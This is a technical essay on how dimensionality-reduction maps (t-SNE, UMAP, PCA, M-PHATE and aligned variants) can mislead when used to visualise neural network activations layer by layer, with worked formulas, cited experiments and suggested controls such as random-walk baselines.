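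A t-SNE map can make weakly separated clusters look well separated. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is each point's average distance to the nearest other cluster minus its average distance within its own, divided by the larger of the two. If points are 1 apart within a cluster and 10 apart across two clusters, the score is $(10-1)/10 = 0.9$. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.499 and lowers the score to about 0.005, but both datasets have exactly the same t-SNE maps. More generally, Bergam and colleagues prove that a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score above zero.

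They also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE map was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Reducing the data with PCA first, as many analysts do, breaks the exact equality, but datasets with very different separation still produced similar maps.

The proofs do not cover UMAP. In the experiments, UMAP showed the same clusters for the real cells and the impostor, though in different positions. This fits the formula for UMAP's weights, which do not change when a constant is added to the distances themselves rather than to their squares. Both methods were also very unstable on nearly equidistant points. Changing the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by at most about 1% produced strikingly different maps.

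Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can help t-SNE recover clusters that noise has obscured, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. Their impostor also keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so its map correctly shows which points are closest to which. But the map can't show whether the difference between near and far is large or tiny, and a claim that a layer "cleanly separates" two kinds of input depends on that difference.

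t-SNE distorts outliers in a similar way. Bergam and colleagues prove that, whatever the data, no finished t-SNE map can place one point farther from the others than a small multiple of the spread of those other points. When they mapped 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. PCA is probably the better place to start when looking for a few unusual activations.

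### Torn sheets and fractures

To explain tearing, Liu, Ma and Zhong (*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, 2024) freeze a finished map, add one point $x$ to the full space, and place it at the position $f(x)$ on the map that minimises the loss. If $f$ were continuous, as it is for PCA, moving $x$ a little would move $f(x)$ a little.

In t-SNE, a small change in a point's input can move it far across the map. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping clusters and moved a new point steadily from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. Near the midpoint, the loss has two distant low regions separated by a ridge, so a point that belongs partly to both clusters is placed wholly in one. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity because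 it makes the cluster membership of ambiguous points look certain.

A discontinuity that fractures the map is more local. When t-SNE uses too few neighbours, the loss has many small local minima across the map, and points get stuck in them and form small clusters in arbitrary places. The number of neighbours depends on a setting called perplexity. In the same example, a perplexity of 5 fractured the map, while 50 did not.

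Each problem has its own test, and neither test requires labels:

- The perturbation score detects false separation. It shifts one activation by a moderate amount along each of the data's top three principal directions, forwards and backwards, and records the farthest that its place on the page moves. High scores mark points close to a jump.
- The singularity score detects fractures. It measures how sensitive a point's position is to an extremely small shift, using the curvature of the loss around it. High scores scattered across the whole map suggest that the perplexity is too low, and Liu and colleagues recommend raising it until the highest scores stop falling quickly.

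The clearest example of tearing is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. With 1,000 points and a perplexity of 150, t-SNE cut the sheet into two pieces. High perturbation scores appeared exactly along the cut. Two earlier diagnostics, EMBEDR and scDEED, marked most of the map as unreliable and so did not locate the cut. Raising the perplexity does not guarantee an intact map, since 150 is already high for 1,000 points.

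Liu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier's activations, mapping its features for ordinary photographs together with those for pictures of textures, which it had never seen in training. Some textures landed inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars, although in the full feature space they resembled both groups. Using the perturbation score to detect these misplaced points gave an average AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the score is useful as a warning but too weak to correct the map.

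Both scores assume that changing a single point barely affects the rest of the map. In tests on datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, Liu and colleagues found that adding one point changed the layout by about 3 to 7% of its overall size. But when Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one more at the overall mean, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The same thing happened with 5,000 points.

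The location of the extra point explains most of the conflict. In so many dimensions, random points lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as from their mean, so a point added at the mean becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably. Researchers sometimes plot a group's average alongside its members, and leaving such averages out of the fit would be safer.

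### Why a row of separate maps misleads the eye

Separate maps of layers 10 and 11 do not show what changed between the layers, even if each map is good. The loss depends only on distances between points on the map, so rotating, mirroring or shifting the whole map does not change it. Procrustes alignment can undo those differences, but not the rearranged clusters that Rauber, Fadel and colleagues warned about. When clusters have no links between them, rearranging them barely changes the loss. Five such clusters spaced around a circle can appear in 12 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images. The order may differ between seeds for the same layer, so a cluster that moves from left to right between two panels may not have moved at all in the full space.

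How much this matters depends on the data. McInnes and colleagues used Procrustes alignment to compare maps of small samples with a map of the full set of a million cells. UMAP's map of a 5% sample was closer to UMAP's full map than t-SNE's map of a sample of any size was to t-SNE's full map. It is sensible to fit the same layer with several seeds first. If two maps of layer 10 differ as much as the maps of layers 10 and 11, the difference between the layers' maps is not evidence that the representation changed.

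PCA involves no random sampling of this kind, but a row of PCA maps has a similar problem. Suppose the variance at layer 10 is 5.1 along one direction and 5.0 along another, and at layer 11 it is 5.0 and 5.1. The activations have hardly changed, but the two axes swap and the picture flips across its diagonal. The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, so a map may appear mirrored. If a third direction overtakes one of the two, the new map plots that direction instead. UMAP's spectral starting layout can have the same problem, because the eigenvectors it uses can also change order and sign.

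Measures of how well each map matches its own full-dimensional space, such as the share of true neighbours it preserves, can be compared between maps even when the pictures themselves can't.

### How careful users work

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on UMAP in *Embryology of a Language Model* and acknowledge its faults. They map a small two-layer language model at several moments in its training. Each point represents a token in its context by 16 numbers, one per attention head, rather than by activations. Each number measures how changes to one head's weights relate to the model's error on that token. Mapping activations raises the same problems, and the same precautions apply.

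They drew the maps with `n_neighbors` at values from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in all of them. They varied `min_dist` from 0 to 0.5 and saw little difference. They also restricted their claims to large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other, and supported the main claims with measurements made outside the map. For example, the cloud of points thickens as the model learns to continue repeated sequences. Over the same period, the second principal component's share of the variance among the tokens involved rises from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the thickening isn't just a product of the layout.

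Their most novel finding is a "fin" of space characters that follow other spaces, which they would have missed with PCA alone. The fin does not show in a plot of the first three components. Components three to six each account for between 0.2 and 0.6% of the variance, so there was no strong reason to plot the third but not the others. UMAP made the pattern visible, and averages of the original 16 numbers, grouped by how many spaces come before the token, confirmed that the model treats long runs of spaces differently.

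Those averages are stronger evidence than the repeated drawings. A pattern that appears at every setting doesn't depend on the settings, but it could still be a distortion, because all the drawings share UMAP's weak repulsion and insensitivity to density. The averages support a difference between tokens, but they don't establish that the fin is a separate piece. It is detached from the main body at one point in training and attached again later. Showing a real break would require finding one among the original vectors.

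The same standard applies to the addition study's map of the final layer. That map has no path dependence, so alignment cannot have produced its continuous curves. But it doesn't show the intrinsic geometry directly, because UMAP keeps only an approximate list of neighbours from the full space before it starts the layout.

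## Mapping all layers together

A joint map only makes sense if there is a meaningful distance between an activation at layer 3 and one at layer 20.

### When layers can share a map

In a transformer, the residual stream provides that distance. Each layer, or block, adds two outputs to the stream, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both outputs have the same coordinates as the stream, so a joint map can include them too.

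The layers of a plain network have no common coordinates, but an analyst can construct some from a common set of inputs. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) does this for whole models. It runs every saved copy of several models on the same sequences and joins each copy's predictions into one vector, so every copy becomes a point in the same space. For layers, one could replace each input's activation with a list of its distances to the activations of all the inputs at that layer. With 100 inputs, the list has 100 numbers, however wide the layer is. An input then moves between layers only if its distances to other inputs change, so the square that turned and shifted in the earlier example would not move.

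### GPT-2 and LLaMa in one picture

Ning and colleagues made joint maps of GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B. They ran passages from books published before 1919 through each model, 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa. In every block they recorded six vectors per token: the normalised input to attention, the attention output, the residual stream after that addition, and the same three for the MLP. To save computation, they first used PCA to shorten LLaMa's vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512. (They call the first model GPT-2 Large, but they number its blocks 0 to 11, which matches the smallest GPT-2.)

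How they prepared the data strongly affects what the maps can show. For the maps of layers, they left out the first token of each passage because its activation vectors are far longer than the rest. They scaled the other vectors to unit length because activations grow with depth, and the later layers would otherwise dominate the variation. They fitted PCA to all these vectors but plotted only averages, taken either over passages (one point per layer and token position) or over positions (one point per layer and passage). They did not centre the data, to keep the origin in place. As a result, PCA's first axis tends to point from the origin towards the overall mean, so it need not be a direction in which the activations differ much.

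Both models showed an orderly progression from layer to layer. In the averages over passages, each GPT-2 layer also contained a wavy curve, which comes from the vectors GPT-2 adds to mark each token's position. LLaMa marks position inside attention instead, and its pattern was less clear. When the data were also averaged over the middle layers, GPT-2's positions formed a helix, with a clear pattern in all 15 pairs of the first six components.

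Their most novel finding is that attention outputs and MLP outputs, taken before the model adds them to the stream, occupied separate regions of the map in the middle blocks of both models. The separation appeared in PCA, with and without unit scaling, and in UMAP maps of individual vectors. For UMAP, they used cosine distance, fitted the map to 100,000 random vectors and then placed 500,000 others on it. A map of one block could show two regions, but only a joint map can show that they persist across blocks. The separation doesn't prove that the two components carry different kinds of information, because the map would look much the same if each component added its own constant vector for every token.

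In some of the LLaMa maps, a few points landed so far from the others that the plot squeezed nearly everything else into a small area. Of six UMAP runs, one was severely squeezed, two moderately and three not at all. Long vectors can't be the cause, since cosine distance ignores length. Ning and colleagues also ruled out vectors of near-zero length, whose direction would be meaningless, because the shortest vector was 0.87 long and the median was 5.73.

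They then traced one run's outliers by hand in the first 15 passages and found them in only two. In one, the only outlier among 90,068 vectors was the output of block 20's MLP at a full stop. The other passage had 137 outliers, all from block 19's attention output and nearly all at a vertical bar, a formatting character. The outlier at the full stop and one at a vertical bar had a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, yet UMAP placed them almost on top of each other. A reader of the map would have taken these false neighbours for one cluster.

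Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers nearly every time, and a full day of adjusting settings did not eliminate them. Ning and colleagues have no firm explanation, but a small group of similar vectors may detach once the sample includes enough of them to fill one another's lists of neighbours. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 2 of the 137 vectors in that one passage, and a sample of 500,000 would include about 12. Attention and MLP outputs still separated in every run, though the outliers made the separation harder to see.

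### Following an input through the layers

An analyst can join an input's points in layer order to form a path through one coordinate system, which neither single-layer maps nor the usual aligned maps can show. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) averages over each prompt's tokens and draws one such path per prompt. It sensibly computes all its measurements in the full space and uses the reduced picture only for illustration.

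A joint PCA map also lets a researcher choose a point on it and move the model's state there while the model runs, because its axes are directions in the residual stream. *Transformer Dynamics* reports doing this at several layers to see whether the path returned to its usual course. The path recovered fairly well after a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended far from its usual course after a move at the very start. A move at layer 31, the second to last, had an even more drastic effect. The layer 31 result is weak evidence about stability, since the state has almost no layers left in which to recover. UMAP doesn't directly support this kind of test, because a point on its map doesn't correspond to a definite state.

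### How layers crowd out inputs

Joint PCA has to divide its two axes between differences among layers and differences among inputs. Let $x_{il}$ be input $i$'s activation at layer $l$, $m_l$ the mean of that layer and $\bar{x}$ the overall mean. With $N$ inputs, the total variation splits exactly into

$$\sum_{i,l}\|x_{il}-\bar{x}\|^2 = N\sum_l\|m_l-\bar{x}\|^2 + \sum_{i,l}\|x_{il}-m_l\|^2.$$

The first term on the right measures how far apart the layers are, and the second measures how much the inputs differ within each layer. Differences between layers can determine both axes of a two-dimensional map even when the second term is larger. Suppose differences between layers account for 30% of the variance, spread evenly over 3 directions, and differences between inputs account for 70%, spread evenly over 100. Each layer direction then has 10% of the variance and each input direction has 0.7%,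 so the map shows only differences between layers.

Joint UMAP can fail in two opposite ways. If neighbouring layers are far apart compared with the distances between inputs within a layer, all 15 nearest neighbours of an activation belong to its own layer. The graph then has no links between layers, and UMAP places each layer in a separate cluster whose position is largely arbitrary. If the layers change activations only slightly, an activation's nearest neighbours may all be the same input at other layers. In a 36-layer model, each input has activations at 35 other layers, more than enough to supply all 15 neighbours. The map then shows a separate strand for each input and gives little information about which inputs resemble each other. Counting how many of the graph's links stay within a layer and how many join an input to itself at another layer helps detect these failures before anyone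 interprets the map.

### Why smooth paths turn into arcs

A joint PCA map often shows an input's path as a smooth arc. A random walk, which adds an unrelated random step each time, produces the same arc, so the arc alone is not evidence of orderly processing. In thousands of dimensions, random steps are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between the walk's positions after $s$ and $t$ steps is then about $|s-t|$ times the squared length of a step. This fixes all the distances between positions, so every such walk has nearly the same shape and produces nearly the same PCA map.

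Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what the drawing looks like. For $n$ positions with steps of length 1, the variation along the $k$-th component is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The total after centring is $(n^2-1)/6$, so for a long walk the $k$-th component's share of the variance is

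$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein print the total before centring, $n(n+1)/2$, but then rescale the shares to add up to 1, which gives the correct result.) The walk does not need to be long. With 36 positions the exact shares are 60.9%, 15.2% and 6.8%, and with only 12 they are 61.6%, 15.7% and 7.2%. A network of ordinary depth is deep enough for the effect.

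The walk's coordinate on component $k$ after $t$ steps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\,\cos\left(\frac{\pi kt}{n}\right).$$

The table gives the first three coordinates, in units of the largest value on component 1.

| Point on the path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| One quarter | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Halfway | 0.00 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
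| Three quarters | −0.71 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| End | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a parabola. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the simulated and predicted curves generally differed by less than the width of the plotted line. The prediction also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, provided they vary in many more directions than there are steps.

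Such a plot is easy to over-interpret. Component 1 could be read as something that develops steadily with depth. Component 2 could be read as something that peaks in the middle layers and then fades, because the sign of a component is arbitrary and a dip can be read as a peak. The essay *the purposeful drunkard* mentions graphs of layer-by-layer activations that people had interpreted this way. It treats the random walk as the null hypothesis for any network whose layers add to a running vector.

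The effect can also occur when the steps aren't random. Shinn (2023) found that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that are shifted copies of one another, even when nothing in them oscillates (*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, described in Dyer and Kording, 2023, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*). *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* explains why this happens with paths. When the similarity of two points depends mainly on how many steps separate them, the table of similarities has nearly constant diagonals, and its main components are approximately sine waves. Neighbouring layers usually resemble each other more than distant ones, so residual-stream paths nearly meet this condition.

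UMAP has a similar problem. Morse's *Blessing of Dimensionality* found that UMAP draws a high-dimensional random walk as a simple line. UMAP links consecutive steps because they are close together, and the extra dimensions keep other steps too far apart to be linked by accident.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) fits a joint PCA to the final-token activations of three instruction-tuned language models, subtracting only the overall mean. In all three, the paths form smooth curves with the layers in order, and the paper presents this consistency as a finding about transformers. A random walk would also give smooth, ordered curves for every model, so the smoothness and order are not evidence that the paths contain something real, although they may.

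The mathematics above describes one walk, but a joint map contains many inputs. If they all moved independently, each path would have its own directions and no single arc would dominate. In practice, each layer adds a similar vector to all inputs, and even a little shared movement is enough to produce a dominant arc. Suppose 1,000 inputs start from the same state and take independent random steps, and each layer also moves them all together by a random step one fifth as long. With enough dimensions to keep the individual steps from overlapping, the first two components follow the shared path, though they hold only about 1% of the variance. The shared movement dominates these components because it adds up across inputs in the same few directions, while the individual movements go in different directions. Averaging over inputs before plotting, as Ning and colleagues did, removes most of the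 individual movement and makes a shared arc even more prominent.

Some arcs do carry information. A commenter on the drunkard essay argues, with only a partial proof, that when a process develops in stages, the turning point of component 2 tends to fall at the midpoint of that development, even if this is not the midpoint in time. External reference points are a better way to settle a particular case. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* keeps its reference points out of the PCA fit, so the axes can't have been fitted to them, and a path that heads toward one is harder to dismiss than a path that only bends.

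### Comparing a path with a random walk

The most direct remedy is to make artificial paths from the network's own updates and map them the same way as the real ones. An update is the difference between an input's activations at consecutive layers. One version applies a different random rotation to each layer's updates, using the same rotation for all inputs, and then adds the rotated updates back up. This keeps the length of every step and how inputs move relative to one another within a layer, but removes any relation between layers. Keeping the lengths matters because real steps are not equally long. Ning and colleagues found a large jump in activation length in the last block, and one axis of a joint PCA could reflect that jump alone.

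Another version keeps the real updates but shuffles their order, so every path still starts and ends where the original did. If the shuffled maps look like the real one, the real map shows nothing about the order in which the layers act. The analyst must shuffle the updates, not the activations. Another reply to the essay suggests resampling the data to break its correlations and repeating the PCA, but that would also destroy the smoothness that any accumulating path has, so even a random walk would seem significant.

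The comparison can reveal drift, a consistent direction of movement across layers. When a walk combines random steps with a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the others behave as they would without it. With $L$ layers, random steps of length $s$ and a drift of length $\delta$ per layer, the drift's variance is $\delta^2L/2s^2$ times that of the random part. At 36 layers, a drift one third as long as the random steps contributes twice as much variance as they do. A first component that explains well over 61% of the variance therefore suggests drift, unless a single large step accounts for the excess. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw such an excess in the weights of an image classifier during training, while the other components resembled a random walk.

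A pull towards a fixed point has the opposite effect. If each layer moved the representation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to some centre before adding its random step, a path that started at the centre would begin to depart from a random walk after about $1/[\alpha(2-\alpha)]$ layers. For a pull of 10% this is about five layers, so a full-length arc across 36 layers is hard to reconcile with a steady pull of that size.

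Moore and Ahmed (2017) argue in *High dimensional random walks can appear low dimensional* that the evolution of an influenza strain may appear low-dimensional only because it resembles a random walk, and that testing PCA on data outside the fit reveals the true dimensionality. To apply this check to a network, one could fit the axes to layers 1 to 18 and project layers 19 to 36 onto them. A random walk would almost stop moving on that map, because its new steps are nearly at right angles to the old axes. Holding out some inputs instead of layers would not work as well, since the held-out inputs would show the same shared arc.

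### Subtracting each layer's mean

Subtracting the layer mean $m_l$ from each activation $x_{il}$ removes the between-layer term from the variance, which also removes the shared arc. The joint map can then use both axes to show differences between inputs.

Subtracting each layer's mean also discards any change the layer makes to all inputs alike. If every prompt is an addition problem and the model starts to represent this at layer 10, the change affects every prompt and disappears from the map. The subtraction also hides how far each input moved and which inputs moved at all. Suppose half the inputs stay still between two layers while the other half move 10 units to the right. The mean moves 5 units to the right, so after subtraction the first half appear to move 5 units left and the second half 5 units right. If only one input in ten moves, the stationary inputs appear to move 1 unit left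 and the moving ones 9 units right. The map therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network.

The subtraction doesn't remove every arc either. If two groups of inputs drift apart in random steps, the difference between their means is a random walk, which PCA will also show as an arc. Later layers may also still dominate the map because their activation vectors are longer. Dividing each layer by its overall spread fixes that, but hides any real growth in the differences between inputs. Plotting the original and centred maps side by side is a reasonable compromise, though both still need to be compared with artificial paths.

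### M-PHATE and what it would need to follow layers

M-PHATE, the method from *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks*, reduces crowding by fixing in advance which points can be directly linked. Each point is a hidden unit at one epoch (one pass through the training data). The method records the activations of unit $i$ on $p$ inputs at epoch $\tau$, then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation to give a vector $T(\tau,i)$. Every vector has $p$ entries, so units from layers of any width can be compared. The squared distance between two vectors is $2p(1-r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the units' responses, so two units are close when they respond to the same inputs.

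The links between points have the weights

$$K\big((\tau,i),(\upsilon,j)\big)=\begin{cases}\exp\left(-\|T(\tau,i)-T(\tau,j)\|^\alpha/\sigma_{(\tau,i)}^\alpha\right) & \text{same epoch},\\[4pt] \exp\left(-\|T(\tau,i)-T(\upsilon,i)\|^2/\epsilon^2\right) & \text{same unit, different epochs},\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The original formula labels both kinds of link "intraslice" by mistake. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues, 2024) restates the method correctly. The scale $\sigma_{(\tau,i)}$ is the distance from unit $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same epoch, so it is smaller where units are crowded. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how sharply the weight falls with distance. The scale $\epsilon$ is the same everywhere, so a unit that changes quickly has weak links to its own past.

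M-PHATE then makes the weights symmetric and divides each row by its sum. The result is a matrix $P$ of probabilities for hopping from one point to another. The matrix $P^t$ gives the probabilities after $t$ hops, and PHATE defines the distance between two points as

$$\|\log P^t(a)-\log P^t(b)\|,$$

where $P^t(a)$ is the row for point $a$. Two points are close if hops from them lead to similar places. Finally, multidimensional scaling arranges the points on the page to match these distances as well as it can.

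The first demonstration used a digit classifier with three layers of 64 units over 300 epochs, giving 57,600 points. The map showed large jumps in the early epochs and smaller ones as training settled, and units from different layers often lay together. Ordinary t-SNE on the same data placed units near their own earlier and later states but separated them from most of their neighbours from the same epoch.

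A second experiment trained networks on five tasks in turn and measured how stable the clusters on the map were after each switch. Across nine combinations of task type and training method, more stable clusters were associated with lower final error, with a correlation of about −0.94. Much of this correlation comes from the three combinations in the hardest task type, which had both the highest errors and the least stable clusters. In the easiest task type the order was reversed, and the method with the least stable clusters had the lowest error. The map is probably more useful for detecting that a network has reorganised than for predicting how well it will perform.

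These maps follow units through training, and each unit stays in its layer. To follow inputs through layers instead, each point would have to represent one input at one layer. Links within a layer would join similar inputs, which works at any layer width. Links between layers would join an input to itself, with weights based on the distance between its representations. This distance can be measured in the residual stream, where layers share coordinates, although growing activations would weaken the links between late layers unless the analyst rescaled them. Without shared coordinates, the analyst could give all links between layers the same fixed weight, but the map would then not show how far an input moved.

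The analyst also has to balance the two kinds of link. With 36 layers, each point could have 35 links to the same input at other layers, and if those outweighed the links to similar inputs, the map would again become a bundle of strings. The matrix would also be very large. The addition study's 10,000 sums at 36 layers make 360,000 points and about 3.6 billion possible within-layer entries, so the analyst would have to keep only the entries for each point's nearest neighbours.

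Xie and colleagues' work is a partial template for mapping layers. They extended M-PHATE to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, by linking each unit to itself across both time steps and epochs. They also tested the method on simulated systems with known behaviour. A useful simulation for layers would apply the network's own updates in shuffled order, because linking each input to itself across layers would tend to smooth even a random path.

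## Aligning the maps of successive layers

The umap-learn guide lists three ways to align the maps of successive layers. The analyst can fit the maps separately and rotate them onto each other afterwards, start each map from the finished layout of the previous one, or fit all the maps at once while limiting how far an input may move between them. According to the guide, fitting all the maps at once should generally align them best. But it lets the layers influence one another until the fit ends, which can break up a layer that is really in one piece.

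### Rotating finished maps

Procrustes alignment, which undid the quarter turn in the square example, works just as well on finished maps. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the coordinates of the same inputs on two maps, both centred. The best rotation or reflection $Q$ minimises

$$\|XQ-Y\|^2 = \|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotating a map doesn't change its size, so minimising the mismatch means making the trace as large as possible. Factoring $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$, with the singular values $\sigma_k$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, gives

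$$\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ)=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma\,U^\top QV)=\sum_k \sigma_k Z_{kk}, \qquad Z=U^\top QV.$$

$Z$ is a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives the solution $Q=UV^\top$. The remaining mismatch is $\|X\|^2+\|Y\|^2-2\sum_k\sigma_k$. Multiplying the rotated map by $\sum_k\sigma_k/\|X\|^2$ also allows for a change of size.

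Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, turn the same quantities into a similarity score. For centred maps it simplifies to

$$s=\frac{\sum_k\sigma_k}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|},$$

which equals 1 when the maps match apart from rotation, reflection and size.

Rotation can't fix every difference between two maps. Suppose four clusters sit at the corners of a square, at $(\pm1,\pm1)$, on the maps of layers 10 and 11, but the top two have swapped places. The singular values are 4 and 0, so the score is only 0.5 and the smallest possible mismatch is 8. Leaving the maps as they are gives this mismatch, and so does mirroring one of them, which corrects the top clusters but swaps the bottom ones. Both are equally good Procrustes alignments, so it is arbitrary which two clusters seem to move between the layers.

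Rotation preserves every distance within a map. If a rotated map of layer 11 shows a gap, that gap was already in the map made from layer 11 alone, so no other layer caused it. Rotation is therefore the safest choice when the shape of each layer matters more than smooth movement from one layer's map to the next.

### Starting each map from the last

Using one map's finished layout as the starting point for the next requires no new software, but it can mislead, as Rauber and colleagues showed with a simple control. They took the activations of 2,000 images in a layer of 512 neurons, made 100 identical copies of the data, and mapped the copies in sequence with t-SNE, starting each map from the previous layout. The maps for copies 1 and 50 looked clearly different even though the data were the same.

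This happened because t-SNE hadn't finished optimising. Each map ran for 1,000 steps, so the layout for copy 50 had accumulated 50,000 steps, and it was still changing, though more slowly, between 50,000 and 100,000. If the maps showed layers instead of copies, a reader could easily mistake this leftover optimisation for an effect of depth in the network.

The new map can also miss real movement between layers. Distant points barely affect each other in t-SNE, so if two groups start far apart and the next layer brings them together, they may stay apart on the new map. Rauber and colleagues mainly object that the analyst cannot control how strongly the starting layout biases the result. Mapping identical copies of one layer is an easy way to find out how much movement the procedure creates by itself.

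### Penalising movement in t-SNE

Dynamic t-SNE, Rauber and colleagues' alternative, fits all the maps together and charges each point for moving. With $C[t]$ for the ordinary t-SNE loss of map $t$ and $p_i[t]$ for the place of input $i$ on that map, the total loss for $N$ inputs and $T$ maps is

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}C[t]+\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big\|p_i[t]-p_i[t+1]\big\|^2.$$

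The alignment strength $\lambda$ sets how much movement costs compared with fitting each map well. For any map between the first and the last, the penalty adds

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\Big(2p_i[t]-p_i[t-1]-p_i[t+1]\Big)$$

to the gradient, so it pulls the point towards the midpoint of its places on the two neighbouring maps. If an input sits at 0, 6 and 4 along some line on three successive maps, the penalty pulls its middle position towards 2. The pull is proportional to the distance from the midpoint, and it treats earlier and later maps alike.

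Rauber and colleagues considered and rejected a penalty that would let each point move as far on the map as its activation moved in the full space. Under that penalty, the map could change even if a layer only rotated its activations, as in the square example. Such a change would be unwarranted because a t-SNE map shows only the distances between points, which rotation preserves.

They tested the method on ten clusters of 200 points in 100 dimensions. At each of nine steps, every point moved 10% of the remaining distance towards its cluster's centre, so the clusters only tightened. Without the penalty, the clusters changed places from map to map, even after they had become distinct. With the penalty at $\lambda=0.1$, they kept their relative positions and the tightening was easy to see.

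A second test used the last hidden layer of an image classifier over 100 epochs of training. The penalty again made the maps change smoothly, even between epochs 24 and 25, where the unaligned maps differed a lot. Rauber and colleagues note that the actual change in the activations was unknown. They advise comparing $\lambda=0$ with a low value first, which is sensible because any structure that appears only with the penalty could come from another map.

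### How AlignedUMAP applies the pull

AlignedUMAP, the version of UMAP that fits several maps at once, also pulls each input towards its places on other maps. The source code of UMAP adds this pull to the ordinary attraction and repulsion updates. Whenever the software updates an input on map $m$, it also adds

$$-\lambda\,e^{-(|o|-1)}\,w\,(y_m-y_{m+o})$$

for each nearby map $m+o$. Here $y_m$ is the input's place on map $m$, $o$ is the offset in layers, and $w$ is a weight for that particular tie. The exponential reduces the pull by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra layer of distance. The layout function's default for $\lambda$ is 0.005, and users can change it with the setting `alignment_regularisation`.

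Another setting, `alignment_window_size`, controls how many layers forward and backward count as nearby, according to the guide. In version 0.5.4, though, the loop over offsets runs from $-$window to window$\,-1$, so the window extends one layer less forward than backward. This is probably an oversight, since Python's `range` leaves out its end value and the table of ties has room for the missing layer.

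| Window | Earlier layers that pull | Later layers that pull | Combined strength, earlier | Combined strength, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.37 |

The pull strengths are sums of the exponential factors, assuming equal weights. At a window of 3, the imbalance between pulls from earlier and later maps hardly matters. At a window of 1, it changes how the map can be interpreted, because each map is pulled only by earlier ones. A split that first occurs at layer 20 can't affect the final positions at layer 18 through these pulls.

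With a larger window, structure from late layers can affect the maps of early layers too. The influence can extend beyond the window because layer 20's map affects layer 18's, which affects layer 16's, and so on for as long as the fit runs.

According to piwheels' release list, *umap-learn* 0.5.4 came out in September 2023 and 0.6.0 in November 2026, so anyone interpreting an aligned map should check the loop in the version that made it. Feeding in the layers backwards is also a simple test. With a window of 1 and this loop, it makes the last layer the anchor. If a gap in that layer's map then disappears, the earlier layers probably caused it.

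The software's `update` method can also add a new layer to a finished series, aligning it only with earlier layers. According to the umap-learn guide, this makes the alignment somewhat worse, which may be acceptable to an analyst who mainly wants to keep later layers from influencing the new map.

The guide's plots add another kind of smoothness by joining each point's positions on successive maps with cubic curves. The guide's code can also animate the result. The maps in its example differ only in their UMAP settings, but the same code would work on layers. The positions between layers 10 and 11 would then come entirely from the curve fitting, so a smooth path between those layers would not be evidence about the network.

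### When the pull tears a layer

The attraction between linked neighbours weakens when they are far apart on a map, while the alignment pull grows with the distance between an input's positions on two maps. The table gives the size of each force in a single update, using the layout function's defaults of $a=1.577$, $b=0.895$ and $\lambda=0.005$, a weight of 1 and one adjacent layer.

| Distance on the page | Attraction between linked neighbours | Repulsion between random points | Alignment pull |
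|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.0018 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.10 |

For the alignment pull, "distance" means the distance between an input's positions on two adjacent maps. For the other forces, it means the distance between two inputs on the same map.

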